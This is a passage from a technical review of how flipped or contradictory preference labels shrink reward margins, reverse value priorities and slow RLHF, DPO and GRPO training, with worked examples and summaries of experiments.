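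If the reward is the weight times the item's number, the five labels balance at a weight of about 0.53. The model then gives a 63% chance that someone prefers the higher of two neighbouring items. Without the wrong label, the weight would keep growing. The wrong label can balance the other four partly because it contradicts the model's prediction, which increases its effect on the weight, and partly because it compares items two steps apart. The harm from a flipped label therefore depends on which pair is mislabelled, which a flip rate doesn't measure.

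### Why flips increase the amount of data needed

Flips also make it harder to learn which answer people prefer. Score each label +1 if it favours A and −1 if it favours B. The average of n such scores estimates the lead, with a standard error of about 1/√n when the lead is small. Flips multiply the lead by 1 − 2ε but leave the scatter of individual labels about the same. Detecting a lead that is half as large with the same confidence takes four times as many labels, so the amount of data needed grows as

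1 / (1 − 2ε)²

This factor is 1.6 at a flip rate of 0.1, 2.8 at 0.2, 6.3 at 0.3 and 25 at 0.4. On a pair with a margin of 1, for example, the lead is twice its standard error after about 15 clean labels. At a flip rate of 0.2 this takes about 48 labels, and at 0.4 about 460. (These numbers grow slightly faster than the formula because clean labels on this pair also scatter less.)

Chowdhury and colleagues derive the same factor for their corrected version of DPO. Im and Li find that the number of samples needed for accurate ranking grows at least as fast as this factor when the features of the two kinds of example overlap. When the features are well separated, their bound on the ranking error stays close to zero until the flip rate nears one half, and with a larger dataset it stays there for flip rates even closer to one half. However, they count a ranking as correct whenever the margin has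 the right sign, so a model can rank correctly with a margin of 0.19 when the true margin is 1.

More data will make the direction of the preference more certain but won't restore its strength. With a true margin of 1 and a flip rate of 0.2, the fitted margin is close to 0.57 with ten thousand labels and even closer with a million.

Luo and colleagues explain why a learned preference's strength is more fragile than its direction. Clear-cut comparisons fix the direction because labellers nearly always agree on them. But they provide little information about strength, since margins of 6 and 12 both produce almost unanimous labels. Only close calls provide that information, because the share of dissenting labels varies noticeably with the margin. A flipped label on a close call looks just like ordinary Bradley-Terry variation, so these flips bias every estimate of strength.

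### Why perfectly consistent labels are also a problem

If no labels dissent, increasing the margin m always lowers the logistic loss, so the loss has no finite optimum. *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences* (Azar, Rowland and colleagues, 2024) shows that the penalty for moving away from the starting model cannot prevent this from affecting the policy. When m is infinite, so is e^(m/β), and the best policy never gives B, whatever the value of β.

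This can happen even when people disagree. Azar and colleagues give the example of a pair on which 80% of people prefer A. With only three labels, there is a 51% chance that all three favour A, which makes the data look perfectly consistent. *Group Robust Preference Optimization in Reward-free RLHF* (2024) makes the same point about the usual case, in which each pair has a single label and so looks unanimous on its own.

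Contradictory labels limit this growth. At a flip rate of 0.1, the margin cannot exceed 2.2, and a policy trained with β at 1 multiplies the odds of the preferred answer by at most 9. But the limit is weak when β is small. With β at 0.1 and the same flip rate, the multiplier can be 9 to the tenth power, or about 3.5 billion.

Contradictory labels also shrink a learned preference only if the model pools evidence from similar pairs. A network that memorizes each pair separately can fit a flipped label by learning an ever-larger margin in favor of the wrong response.

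Azar and colleagues suggest that reward models have held up in practice because developers regularize them and they underfit, so their margins never approach infinity. DPO loses this protection because it has no separate reward model. They propose identity preference optimization (IPO), which replaces the logistic loss with a squared one. In Im and Li's notation, this pulls the implicit margin towards a fixed target of 0.5. The optimal margin is then finite when labels are consistent, but flipped labels still weaken the preference. If a share ε of the labels is flipped on a pair that would otherwise be unanimous, those labels pull the margin towards −0.5, and the average target becomes 0.5 × (1 − 2ε), or 0.3 at a flip rate of 0.2.

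### When people contradict each other more about one value than another

If every comparison had the same flip rate, a larger true margin would always produce a larger fitted margin. Training on such labels would weaken a model's preferences but leave them ranked by strength in the same order. Flip rates probably vary, however, because both people and AI judges disagree more about some matters than others.

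Suppose that accuracy and caution add to the reward separately. A more accurate answer has a true margin of 1.0 over a less accurate one that is equally cautious. A more cautious answer has a true margin of 1.5 over a less cautious one that is equally accurate. Labels about accuracy rarely flip (ε = 0.05), while labels about caution often do (ε = 0.35). The model learns each value from pairs that differ only in that value:

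| Value | True margin | Flip rate | Observed preference rate | Fitted margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 1.0 | 0.05 | 71% | 0.89 |
| Caution | 1.5 | 0.35 | 60% | 0.39 |

Now the model scores a new pair in which answer A is more accurate and answer B is more cautious. The true margin is 0.5 in favour of B, so 62% of error-free labels would favour B. The fitted margin is 0.5 in favour of A, so the model predicts that 62% will favour A. Both values still have the right sign, and the model would pass any test that examined one of them at a time, but it has reversed their priority.

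Even if every labeller had considered caution overwhelmingly important, the model would still have ranked it second, because at a flip rate of 0.35 no fitted margin can exceed 0.62, which is below the 0.89 that the model learned for accuracy. Training pairs in which the two values conflict could correct this ranking, because their labels bear directly on which value takes priority, but only if there were enough of these pairs to outweigh the rest.

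Whether the reversal is an error depends on why the labels about caution conflict. If the cause is misclicks, everyone's true margin favours B and the model is wrong. Suppose instead that everyone agrees about accuracy, 65% of people favour caution with a margin of 1.5, and the other 35% oppose it just as strongly. In a vote on the new pair, only about 43% would choose B, because most of the 65% prefer it only narrowly, while nearly all of the 35% reject it. The model's preference for A then matches the vote but conflicts with the majority's ranking of the two values. The developer cannot tell from the labels alone whether the model should follow the vote or the ranking.

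A uniform flip rate shrinks large margins the most, so it can also change which answer wins when several considerations are involved. Suppose one answer has a single advantage worth 3, and the other has two advantages worth 1.2 each. The first answer should win by 0.6. At a flip rate of 0.2, the single advantage shrinks to 1.22 and the other two to 0.67 each, so the second answer wins by 1.34 to 1.22. Flips therefore favour several moderate advantages over one decisive one, such as the absence of a dangerous error.

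Some evidence indicates that noise affects different kinds of preference unequally. *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) reports that reward models' average accuracy on RewardBench fell from 84% to 76% when random labels replaced half of the originals in their training data. Accuracy in the safety category held up better than in others, staying between 74% and 90% except when all labels were random. The paper suggests that safety preferences have a clearer signal, which would fit the arithmetic, since a larger true margin leaves a larger fitted margin. But accuracy depends only on the signs of the margins, so these figures don't show whether safety also kept its priority over other values.

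### Random flips and systematic errors

The label flips discussed so far are independent of what the answers contain. Errors that follow a pattern in the answers can have a very different effect, even at the same average rate.

Suppose the labels are meant to reward accuracy, and the more accurate answer is also the longer one in 80% of pairs. If 20% of labels flip at random, the model learns a weaker preference for accuracy. Now suppose instead that the labels are wrong on every pair where the more accurate answer is shorter, and right on all the others. The flip rate is still 20%, but every label now favours the longer answer, so a model can fit the labels perfectly by preferring length. No label contradicts that preference and weakens it, and the model chooses the less accurate answer whenever that answer is longer.

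Luo and colleagues describe the general version of this case. When label flips are independent of the features and the features are symmetrically distributed, DPO's fit shrinks but still points in the right direction, apart from sampling error. But if labels flip exactly where the true preference disagrees with another preference, the recorded labels match that other preference, and DPO moves towards it. This can happen even when most of the labels are correct.

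They also measured both effects in simulations of a linear preference with 10 or 50 features, using 2,000 or 8,000 comparisons. With random flips, ordinary DPO's total error was 16% of the size of the true preference on clean labels, 36% at a flip rate of 0.1 and 87% at 0.4. Scaling the preference by 1 − 2ε would alone produce errors of 20% and 80% at those two flip rates. The rest comes from the greater shrinkage of large margins and from sampling error.

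In another set of simulations, the researchers made flips more likely on pairs where a feature unrelated to the true preference was high. With skewed features, the angle between the learned and true preferences was about 16 degrees at a flip rate of 0.1 and 58 degrees at 0.4. Averaged over four flip rates, it was 34 degrees, compared with 22 degrees for random flips. Random flips also produced an angle, because they make any finite sample less informative, but they did not consistently bias the model towards a particular wrong answer. When the features were symmetrically distributed, the same kind of non-random flips left the direction unbiased, so the pattern of errors was not enough by itself to redirect the model.

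Im and Li expect their guarantee to hold even if each label has its own flip probability, with the average replacing ε. In the length example, the average flip rate is only 20% but the model still learns the wrong preference, so the guarantee needs a further condition. The average can safely replace ε if the flips don't depend on the answers' content, or if the pairs are so similar that it doesn't matter which ones are flipped.

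Shuffling the order of the answers makes an AI judge's position bias nearly meet this condition, but it doesn't reduce a bias towards longer answers. Collecting more labels makes a model more certain of a weakened preference that still favours the better answer, but if the errors depend on answer length, it makes the model more certain that longer answers are better.

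## What do trained networks do with contradictory labels?

The formula for the fitted margin describes a model that learns the exact log-odds of the training labels for each kind of pair. Real networks train on limited data, usually stop before the loss reaches its minimum, and generalize between pairs in ways nobody specifies. Researchers test how closely these networks follow the formula by flipping labels in existing datasets and retraining.

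### Reward models stay accurate while their margins shrink

Shen and colleagues trained four reward models, ranging from 350 million to 7 billion parameters, on four public datasets. With 30% of the training labels flipped, the models kept between 79% and 95% of their peak accuracy on held-out pairs, and at least 88% in 14 of the 16 model-dataset combinations. But their predicted probabilities moved closer to 0.5 as the flip rate rose.

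The formula predicts both results. At a flip rate of 0.3, the predicted preference falls from 73% to 59% on a pair with a true margin of 1, and from 95% to 68% on a pair with a true margin of 3. Accuracy depends only on whether the prediction is above one half, so both pairs count as correct with or without the flips. Accuracy still falls somewhat, because flips make a finite dataset less informative and the model gets the sign wrong on more pairs with a true margin near zero.

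Reporting accuracy as a percentage of its peak also makes the losses look small, because a model that guesses is right half the time. If the peak were 70%, guessing would score 71% of it. The worst result, for Llama 2 7B on Anthropic's HH-RLHF conversations, would then be an accuracy of 55%, which is 5 points above guessing instead of 20. The best result would be 67%.

HH-RLHF was one of two datasets on which predictions moved to 0.5 fastest, and Shen and colleagues suggest that its labels were noisier to begin with. The effects of existing and added flips on the lead multiply, so the total flip rate can be considerably higher than the rate an experimenter adds. If 25% of the original labels were already flipped, adding 30% noise would leave 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2 of the true lead, which is equivalent to a single flip rate of 40%.

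Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, trained two reward models for one pass over HH-RLHF with 0 to 50% of the labels flipped and measured their margins, repeating each run with several random seeds. The average margin of DeBERTa, which has 86 million parameters, halved when 16% of the labels were flipped. Gemma 2 2B, which is 23 times larger, reached the same reduction at 33%.

The formula gives halving points of about 24% for a clean margin of 1 and 15% for a clean margin of 3, so DeBERTa's result is within its range but Gemma's is not. Even the smallest margins shrink by a factor of 1 − 2ε, so at a flip rate of 25% every margin should be at most half its clean size. Wu suggests that a larger network is more robust, but the two models also differ in architecture and training settings, and nothing in the formula would explain the gap.

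At a flip rate of 10%, DeBERTa's accuracy fell by 0.9 percentage points, but it reversed its choice on 11.3% of the test pairs. About 6.1% of pairs must therefore have gone from right to wrong and 5.2% from wrong to right. Most of these reversals cancel out in the accuracy figure, which also doesn't show that the margins shrank. Two models trained on clean labels with different seeds would presumably also differ on some pairs.

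Flipping labels also changed what the scores depended on. The correlation between an answer's score and its length rose from 0.16 with the original labels to 0.29 at a flip rate of 30%. Flipping half the labels left no information in them, but the model still tended to rank longer answers higher. Random flips should weaken every learned preference, but they don't remove a tendency that comes from the network rather than the labels.

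Newer experiments show the same gradual loss of accuracy. *Beyond Binary Preferences* replaced half of the original labels with random ones, and accuracy fell by 8.6 points. This reversed only about a quarter of all labels, because a random label matches the original half the time. When every label was random, accuracy fell to 53%, close to chance. *PaTaRM* (2025) also reports that a Bradley-Terry reward model declined steadily, reaching random performance at a flip rate of 50%.

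Shen and colleagues found that flipping 30% of labels in one dataset lowered calibration error, the gap between a model's stated confidence and how often it is right, from 0.183 to 0.086. This would happen if the original model was overconfident, since shrinking its margins would bring its confidence closer to its accuracy. *TUR-DPO* (2026) reports the opposite for DPO on grade-school mathematics problems, where calibration error rose from 0.101 to 0.162 at the same flip rate. A model that matches flipped labels perfectly will be underconfident about clean ones, so calibration doesn't reliably reveal flips or improve with them.

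### Policies lose more than reward models do

Gao and colleagues used DPO to train a 770-million-parameter policy to summarize Reddit posts and to hold helpful conversations. They took the correct labels from a separate 11-billion-parameter reward model and then corrupted them. The same reward model scored the final answers, and the win rate is the share of prompts on which the trained policy's answer scored higher than the starting model's.

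Below a noise rate of 30%, each additional 10 points of noise lowered the win rate by less than 10 points. Above 40%, the same increase lowered it by 20 to 30 points. At 45% noise, the trained policy still beat the model it started from more than half the time. At 50%, where the labels were random, it won less than half the time, so training had made it worse.

The decline accelerates partly because the number of labels needed rises steeply as the flip rate approaches 50%. Learning which answer people prefer takes 25 times as many labels at a flip rate of 40% as with clean data, and 100 times as many at 45%. A dataset of fixed size can still have enough labels to show which answer is preferred in most cases after the first few increases, but near 50% it has too few for the weaker preferences.

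Gao and colleagues corrupted the labels by flipping them at random, by simulating a labeller who hesitates between close answers, and by adding random errors to the reward model's scores. At equal noise rates, all three did similar harm. According to the formula, flips compress large margins more than hesitation does, but this would barely show up in a win rate, which records only which answer is better, not by how much.

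Two newer experiments indicate that flipped labels can lower win rates substantially even at flip rates of 30% or less. *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* compared DPO trained on flipped labels head to head with DPO trained on clean ones, so a 50% win rate would mean no harm. The version trained on flipped labels won 45.9% of the time at a flip rate of 10% and 34.5% at 30%. In *TUR-DPO*, DPO's win rate fell from 58.7% with clean labels to 56.2%, 47.6% and 42.1% at flip rates of 10%, 20% and 30%. Both experiments found a loss of about 16 points at a flip rate of 30%, which fits Gao and colleagues' limit of less than 10 points for each 10-point rise in the flip rate.

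### Separation and sample size

Im and Li explain why some preferences withstand many flips and others do not. Their theorem concerns the network's internal representation of each example, which is a long list of numbers that can be treated as a direction in space. Examples where one response is correct cluster around one direction, and examples where the other is correct cluster around a second. If the clusters are far enough apart, the model ranks nearly all new examples correctly as long as

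ε ≤ 1/2 − C × ((2 + γ)/γ) × √(log N / N)

where N is the number of training examples, γ measures how tightly each cluster is packed, and C is a constant whose value the theorem does not give. Increasing N from 1,000 to 10,000 reduces the square root from 0.083 to 0.030, so the tolerable flip rate moves nearly two thirds of the remaining distance towards one half. Loosening the clusters from γ = 2 to γ = 1/8 has the opposite effect, because the middle factor rises from 2 to 17.

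Im and Li tested this by fine-tuning all the weights of Llama 3.1 8B on collections of statements about particular behaviours, with flip rates from 0 to 50% and three different losses, including DPO. The clusters are about 18 units apart in the collection about making "acausal trades" (bargains between parties who cannot communicate), but only 5 units apart in the one about wanting to remove safety precautions. Accuracy began its steady decline at a lower flip rate on the second collection than on the first.

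Separation also depends on the model. An instruction-tuned version of Llama 3.1 8B separated both collections more widely than the base model and was more robust, while the smaller Llama 3.2 3B separated them less and was the least robust. A developer could therefore measure this distance before training to estimate how vulnerable a preference is. However, the decisions in these collections are much simpler than choosing between two long answers, and accuracy again doesn't show how far the margins shrank.

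### Majority votes and individual labels

All of these experiments used artificial contradictions. Zhang and colleagues studied contradictions already present in their data by training Llama 3 8B reward models on two versions of it. One version reduced each pair's labels to a majority vote, while the other included every annotator's label as a separate training example. The table gives the average probability each model assigned to the answer it rated higher, so 0.5 would mean indifference.

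| Held-out pairs | MultiPref, majority vote | MultiPref, all labels | HelpSteer2, majority vote | HelpSteer2, all labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High agreement | 0.786 | 0.669 | 0.751 | 0.718 |
| Mostly judged a tie | 0.663 | 0.580 | 0.673 | 0.631 |
| Contested | 0.798 | 0.663 | 0.722 | 0.678 |
| Strongly contested | 0.820 | 0.690 | 0.731 | 0.694 |

High agreement means no annotator rejected the majority's choice. Contested pairs are those where annotators' preferences diverge, and on the strongly contested ones, annotators on both sides thought the answer they preferred was significantly better.

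When labels are set by majority vote, a pair that splits annotators three to one gets the same label as a unanimous pair, so nothing in the training labels teaches the model to be less certain about it. This explains the first MultiPref column, where predictions were at least as strong for contested pairs as for uncontested ones.

Including every label should have fixed this if the model had learned about each pair separately, because a three-to-one split corresponds to a prediction of 75%, while unanimous labels push the prediction towards 100%. Instead, predictions fell almost equally, to 66.9% on high-agreement pairs and 66.3% on contested ones. Contradictory labels on some pairs had weakened the model's preferences even on pairs with unanimous labels.

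A rough calculation shows that the weakening was nearly even within each dataset, as though a single flip rate applied to almost all pairs. On MultiPref, the proportional drop in the model's average lead matches a flip rate of 20% on high-agreement pairs and 23% on contested pairs. On HelpSteer2, where annotators disagreed less, the equivalent rates are 7% and 10%.

This is probably because the network pools evidence across pairs and cannot easily distinguish the ones people will dispute. Differences in length and format, which cause many of the disagreements, also occur in pairs where everyone agrees. If annotators usually prefer the more detailed answer, the model may predict a strong preference whenever one answer is far more detailed, even though people are also likely to disagree about such pairs. That could explain why its predictions were strongest on the strongly contested MultiPref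 pairs, though there were only 74.

On HelpSteer2, the researchers also trained a model to predict the annotators' 1-to-5 scores. With aggregated scores, the model rated the two answers an average of 0.81 points apart on high-agreement pairs, 0.71 on contested pairs and 0.41 on ties, so it distinguished ties much better. But the gap was largest, at 0.83, on strongly contested pairs. A single score for each answer cannot represent two groups with opposite views, so Zhang and colleagues also tried reward models that predict a distribution.

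### When a network memorizes a flipped label

A network cannot fit two opposite labels on the same pair, whatever its size. But when each pair has only one label, a large enough network can learn the general preference and memorize the flipped labels as exceptions.

*Reason to Rote* (2025) shows this happening in stages. Its language models learned addition from data that included wrong sums, such as 3012 + 2473 = 7143. By step 4,000, the models gave the correct answer to nearly all the mislabelled problems, even though those answers never appeared in training. With more training, they learned to reproduce the wrong sums but still solved new problems almost perfectly.

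The usual explanation is that correct labels reinforce each other. *Why LoRA Resists Label Noise* (2026) works this out for low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a method that freezes a model's weights and trains a small number of added ones. Correct labels push the added weights in a shared direction, while individual errors push them in unrelated directions, so the ratio of correct signal to error grows with the square root of the number of examples. The model therefore learns the shared pattern first. Once it fits the correct labels, they push the weights very little, and most of the remaining push comes from the errors.

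This suggests that stopping training early or limiting how many weights can change could prevent memorization. Some evidence supports both. In *Weed Out, Then Harvest* (2025), a model fine-tuned on question classification with 20% of labels wrong also fitted the clean examples first and the wrong ones gradually afterwards. *Analyzing the Effect of Noise in LLM Fine-tuning* (2026) cites experiments in which LoRA and similar methods withstood 20 to 60% label noise better than training every weight did.

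*Unveiling Memorization-Generalization Coexistence* (2026) found the opposite order in networks learning arithmetic, which fitted the noisy labels before the clean ones when every update used the whole dataset. Larger networks memorized faster, and the difference between noisy and clean labels was greatest when noise was rare. The paper attributes this to each noisy label's stronger influence on the updates. Early stopping would not help in that case, because the network would already have learned the errors.

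These tasks all have a definite answer. For reward models, the most relevant evidence comes from *Command A* (2025), a report by the AI company Cohere on its model of that name. Cohere's reward models memorized so heavily that performance collapsed on a second pass over the same data, so Cohere trained them on each example only once. Wu's models were also trained on each pair only once, which may be why their margins shrank instead of recovering through memorization.

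The models in *Beyond Binary Preferences* went through their data five times and still lost less than nine points of accuracy when half of the labels were random, so the number of passes alone does not determine how much noisy labels reduce accuracy. Making memorization harder does not always help. When Gao and colleagues increased dropout, which randomly disables parts of the network during training, their policies performed significantly worse.

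Memorization did little harm to the addition models because addition has an exact rule that still works on every new problem. A preference for clear or careful answers has no such rule, and nothing in the labels distinguishes an error from a real exception. A network that memorizes a wrong label for one pair may therefore make the same error on similar pairs.

### Errors that follow a pattern

The formula's predictions are most accurate when flips are random. *When Human Preferences Flip* (2025) found that when the chance of a flip depends on the pair, DPO's accuracy drops sharply as flips become more common.

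Wu tested another pattern by flipping 30% of labels in order of difficulty. Flipping the labels on pairs with the smallest margins reversed DeBERTa's choice on 40% of test pairs, compared with 23% for pairs with the largest margins and 20% for random flips. This is hard to reconcile with the formula, because labels on near-ties should already be almost evenly split, so reversing them all should change little. The result needs replication, but it would be important if it held up, since people are most likely to mislabel close calls.

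Krestnikov (2026), in *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, compared scattered and consistent errors outside preference training. The main experiments used 5,000 mathematical problems, each appearing once with a correct solution and once with a wrong one. The errors were random in one version of the data, while in the other a single false rule produced all the errors for each type of problem. Krestnikov trained small networks from scratch on these texts and measured the probability they gave the correct solution, as a share of the total they gave to it and every wrong solution the generator could have produced. A network that only reproduced the frequencies in its training data would score 50%.

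With random errors, a network of 86 million parameters gave the correct solution 59.0%. With the consistent false rule, it gave the correct solution 48.8%, or 49.3% when the solutions were of equal length, which is essentially no preference for the truth. Networks with up to 3 billion parameters gave it 55 to 57% with random errors and 49 to 51% with the false rule.

The advantage over random errors is real but much smaller than the usual test suggests. The same network was right 87% of the time on that test, which compares the correct solution with one wrong solution at a time. Suppose a network assigns 50% probability to the correct solution and splits the rest evenly among ten wrong ones. The correct solution would easily win every comparison, even though the network has no overall preference for it. After correcting for this, Krestnikov withdrew an earlier claim that networks reject complicated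 false rules more strongly than simple ones.

The networks usually preferred a consistent false rule when it was more common in the data than the correct one. They preferred the false solution in 72% of pairs when it made up 60% of the data, and in 90% when it made up 80%. The exception was a false rule that altered only the first multiplication in each solution. With that rule, the networks still preferred the correct solution in 55.6% of pairs, and Krestnikov could not explain why.

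In another experiment, a digit in the problem determined which of ten possible errors appeared in the wrong solution. The network could learn this pattern, and the correct solution's share fell to 43–45%. The correct solution still beat the specific wrong one that appeared in training, so the fall may reflect lower confidence in the correct solution rather than a shift towards the false system.

Krestnikov's networks all learned to predict complete solutions, without preference labels or reward margins. A preference label also has only one way to be wrong, so random flips cannot scatter across many wrong answers as arithmetic errors can. The predictability of errors probably still matters in preference training, because a reward model can learn an error that depends on, say, answer length as a separate preference.

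### When both answers are acceptable

Krestnikov's false rules were wrong by definition, but many contradictory labels come from people who each have a reasonable preference. Chen (2026), in *Conflicting Supervision Moves Commitment, Not Capability*, trained Qwen2.5 7B on competition mathematics written under two conventions. In the smaller dataset, half of the solutions gave answers as numerals and half spelled them out, so both conventions were correct. In the main dataset, half of the answers were increased by one, which is mathematically wrong but easier to score. Chen treated adding one as a second convention and tested every model on the same new problems under both conventions.

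| Training data (main dataset) | Correct under A | Correct under B | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convention A only | 48.3% | 1.8% | 50.2% |
| Convention B only | 6.4% | 42.3% | 48.7% |
| Both, shuffled | 31.0% | 21.8% | 52.8% |
| All of A, then all of B | 6.7% | 44.5% | 51.3% |

Total accuracy stayed within 9.7% of constant across twelve arrangements, while the share of correct answers that used convention B ranged from 4% to 87%. In the smaller dataset, where both conventions are correct, total accuracy was between 33% and 38.5%, while B's share ranged from zero to 69%. A benchmark that accepted only convention A would show a collapse in ability when the model had only changed how it wrote the answer.

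When Chen sampled four answers to each problem from models trained on shuffled data, the answers often used different conventions. Mixing conventions is the best response to the training data, since nothing in a new problem indicates which one applies. When the data contained twice as many A solutions as B solutions, 31% of answers used B, close to the 33% that matching frequencies would give.

The order of the data also mattered, especially at the end of training. When the size of each update decayed towards zero, as is usual, B's share stayed between 41% and 49% whether the conventions alternated in short or long blocks. It changed greatly only when all of A came before B. When the update size stayed constant, B's share varied by 22 points across the same alternating arrangements. Marking the convention in each prompt almost entirely removed the effect of order, because the model could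 then learn both conventions and use the one marked in the prompt.

Chen's models learned by imitating written solutions, so they saw hundreds of examples of how to follow each convention. Preference training does less to preserve both options. DPO raises the chosen answer's probability relative to the rejected one's, and nothing in its loss protects the ability to write the rejected kind of answer. Chen's totals therefore don't show that a model trained on conflicting preference labels would remain equally capable of both.

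The finding about frequency is more likely to carry over, because the logistic loss also makes predictions match the share of labels on each side. The order of the labels may also matter. If a developer trains first on labels collected under old instructions and then on labels collected under new ones, the model could follow the new instructions much more closely than their share of the labels would suggest. Shuffling the labels together would instead produce a compromise that matches neither set of instructions.

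## What happens to a model trained against a weakened reward?

Contradictory labels usually leave a reward model with the right ranking but smaller margins, so the policy trained against it moves less. With β at 1, a margin of 3 multiplies the starting model's odds of giving the better answer by about 20. If a flip rate of 0.2 reduces that margin to 1.22, the multiplier falls to 3.4.

Suppose the starting model gives answer B ten times as often as answer A, and people strongly prefer A. After training with the full margin, the best policy gives A 67% of the time. With the weakened margin, it gives A only 25% of the time, even though the reward model still ranks A higher.

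The loss is much smaller when β is small. When β is 0.1, even the weakened margin multiplies the odds of A by about 190,000, so the best policy gives A almost every time.

### Weakening as a change in β

If contradictory labels shrink every margin by the same factor c, the policy's objective becomes

c × average reward − β × divergence = c × (average reward − (β/c) × divergence)

The factor c outside the brackets doesn't affect which policy is best. Training on the shrunken reward therefore has the same optimum as training on the full reward with β increased to β/c. If c is 0.5, a β of 0.1 acts like a β of 0.2, and lowering β from 0.1 to 0.05 restores the original optimum. The same is true of DPO, whose log-odds also move by the fitted margin divided by β.

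Real weakening is less uniform than this. In the example, c is about 0.41 for the margin of 3, so lowering β from 1 to 0.41 restores the multiplier of 20. But the same flips reduce a margin of 1 only to 0.57, so the lower β exaggerates this milder preference, and the policy multiplies those odds by 4.1 instead of the correct 2.7. Where unequal flip rates have reversed the priority of two values, lowering β makes the policy favor the wrong value more strongly, because dividing a margin by a positive number doesn't change its sign.

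### Picking the best of several answers

A developer can also use a reward model without training the policy against it, by sampling n answers to each prompt and keeping the one with the highest score. This method, called best-of-n, uses only the order of the scores. If the starting model gives B ten times as often as A, 16 samples will include at least one A 78% of the time, and in those cases best-of-n returns an A whether A's margin over B is 3, 1.22 or 0.01.

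Best-of-n picks the answer with the highest reward, so weakening the reward uniformly doesn't affect its choice, although generating n answers to every prompt takes a lot of compute. A reversed priority does harm it, because best-of-n then picks the wrong answer however small the margin.

### Why a weak reward slows training

The optimum is where training would end, but developers usually stop earlier. In *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) studied how fast the policy gets there. They define reward variance as the variance of the scores across the current policy's own answers to a prompt. It equals half the average squared margin between two such answers. When the policy chooses between two answers with equal probability, the variance is m²/4, where m is the margin between them, as Ru, Huang and Zhang (2026) point out in *RMO*. Shrinking the margin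 from 3 to 1.22 reduces the variance from 2.25 to 0.37.

Reinforcement learning makes an answer more likely to the extent that its score exceeds the average. If all the answers a policy usually gives have similar scores, there is little to push it in any direction. Razin and colleagues prove that the time needed to raise the average reward by a fixed amount grows at least as fast as

(reward variance)^(−1/3)

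In the two-answer example, this lower bound rises by a factor of about 1.8. Accuracy doesn't appear in the formula. In a simplified setting where each answer has its own parameter, they also prove that training against a reward model with a perfect ranking can be arbitrarily slow, while training against one that ranks almost every pair wrongly can be fast if it scores one good answer far above the rest.

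To test this, they treated the scores of ArmoRM, an existing reward model, as the true reward. They trained five reward models on pairs labelled by ArmoRM and trained a 2.8-billion-parameter policy against each. The five models correctly ranked only 59 to 66% of pairs of the policy's own answers, and their reward variances were between 0.31 and 0.63. For comparison, they compressed ArmoRM's scores without changing their order, which gave a perfectly accurate reward with a variance of 0.11.

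The policy improved significantly more slowly when trained on the compressed reward than on the less accurate ones. For the first couple of epochs (passes over the prompts), training on one of the learned reward models worked better than training on ArmoRM's own scores, which had a variance of 0.26. After one epoch, the gain in true reward had a correlation of 0.83 with reward variance and −0.28 with accuracy on the policy's own answers. These correlations are rough because they come from only a handful of reward models.

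The reward model's accuracy still matters. In another experiment, with four public reward models, training against the one with the highest variance raised that model's own score the most, but the model was inaccurate and the true reward did not rise to match.

### The step from flipped labels to low variance

The theorem applies to low variance, whatever its cause. Flipped labels also provably shrink the fitted margin, given the Bradley-Terry model and enough data. These results suggest, but don't prove, that a reward model trained on flipped labels will have low variance on the answers a policy actually gives. Razin and colleagues varied where the training pairs came from, not the flip rate, and Wu's experiments with flipped labels measured margins on pairs from a dataset. Flips could even increase the variance, because a model trained on limited noisy data makes random scoring errors,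 which spread the scores apart without adding information.

The scale of the rewards also complicates this inference. Multiplying every reward by c multiplies the variance by c², so Razin and colleagues put all their reward models on a common scale before comparing them. That step would cancel any uniform weakening. Their results therefore apply most directly to a reward model that separates the policy's usual answers poorly relative to its overall range. Flipped labels compress large margins more than small ones, so after rescaling, close answers could end up further apart than they would be without the flips.

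Multiplying a weak reward by a constant did not change the pattern in their preliminary experiments. They suggest that when variance is low, noise can dominate the estimated direction of improvement, and multiplication amplifies the noise too. Ru and colleagues instead added a term to DPO that pushes margins apart. Together with two changes to the selection and grouping of training pairs, it raised win rates by an average of 5.2%. This is encouraging, but it doesn't show how much the wider margins contributed.

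### Checkers that make mistakes

For mathematics and programming, developers often replace the reward model with an automatic checker, which compares an answer with a reference solution or runs code against tests. The reward is 1 if the answer passes and 0 if it fails. Suppose the checker accepts a wrong answer with probability a and rejects a correct one with probability b. A correct answer then earns 1 − b on average and a wrong one earns a, so the difference is

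1 − a − b

When both error rates equal ε, the reward gap is multiplied by 1 − 2ε, the same factor by which flipped preference labels shrink the lead. Here, though, training uses the reward directly, without converting it to log-odds. If the error rates are the same on every problem, the gap shrinks equally on all of them.

*Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies, gives error rates for two checkers on the same mathematics test. A rule-based checker rejected 10.4% of correct answers and accepted no wrong ones, which left 90% of the gap in average reward between correct and wrong answers. A language model checker rejected 16.2% of correct answers and accepted 33.6% of wrong ones, which left 50% of the gap.

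Papers disagree on whether such errors lower the final result or only delay it. Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026) argue in *Rate or Fate?* that the outcome depends on the sign of 1 − a − b. If it is positive, the policy approaches the same accuracy as with a perfect checker, but more slowly; a value of 0.5 roughly doubles the number of steps. At zero the policy learns nothing, and below zero it gets worse. In their experiments on Python programming, the direction of learning changed at zero, as predicted. But El Mansouri, Izzati and colleagues (2025) prove in *Noise-corrected GRPO* that a noisy checker leads to strictly lower final accuracy.

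Gupta and Joshi trace the conflict to the penalty for moving away from the starting model, which El Mansouri and colleagues include and Rad and colleagues leave out of their simpler result. This fits the formula for the best policy. Without the penalty, any positive gap eventually makes the policy choose correct answers, but with it, the size of the gap limits how far the policy moves.

In El Mansouri and colleagues' experiments, a 0.6-billion-parameter model reached 74.3% accuracy on grade-school mathematics with a perfect checker. Its accuracy fell to 69.4% when errors left 70% of the gap, 62.2% when they left 30%, and 48.4% when they left 10%. The size of the drop depends heavily on the model. A 3-billion-parameter Llama model lost less than two points on harder problems, even with 30% of the gap left.

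### What normalizing within a group changes

Many of these experiments use group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which samples several answers to the same prompt. It subtracts the group's average reward from each answer's reward and divides the result by the group's standard deviation. If contradictory labels halve all of a reward model's scores, they also halve the standard deviation, so the result is unchanged. Uniform weakening therefore has no effect under GRPO, and there is no need to lower β.

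The division can also do harm when a group's scores are close together, because it magnifies small differences, including those due only to scoring errors. *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025) reports that removing the division improved performance when rewards were noisy and finely graded, but made little difference when they were binary and error-free.

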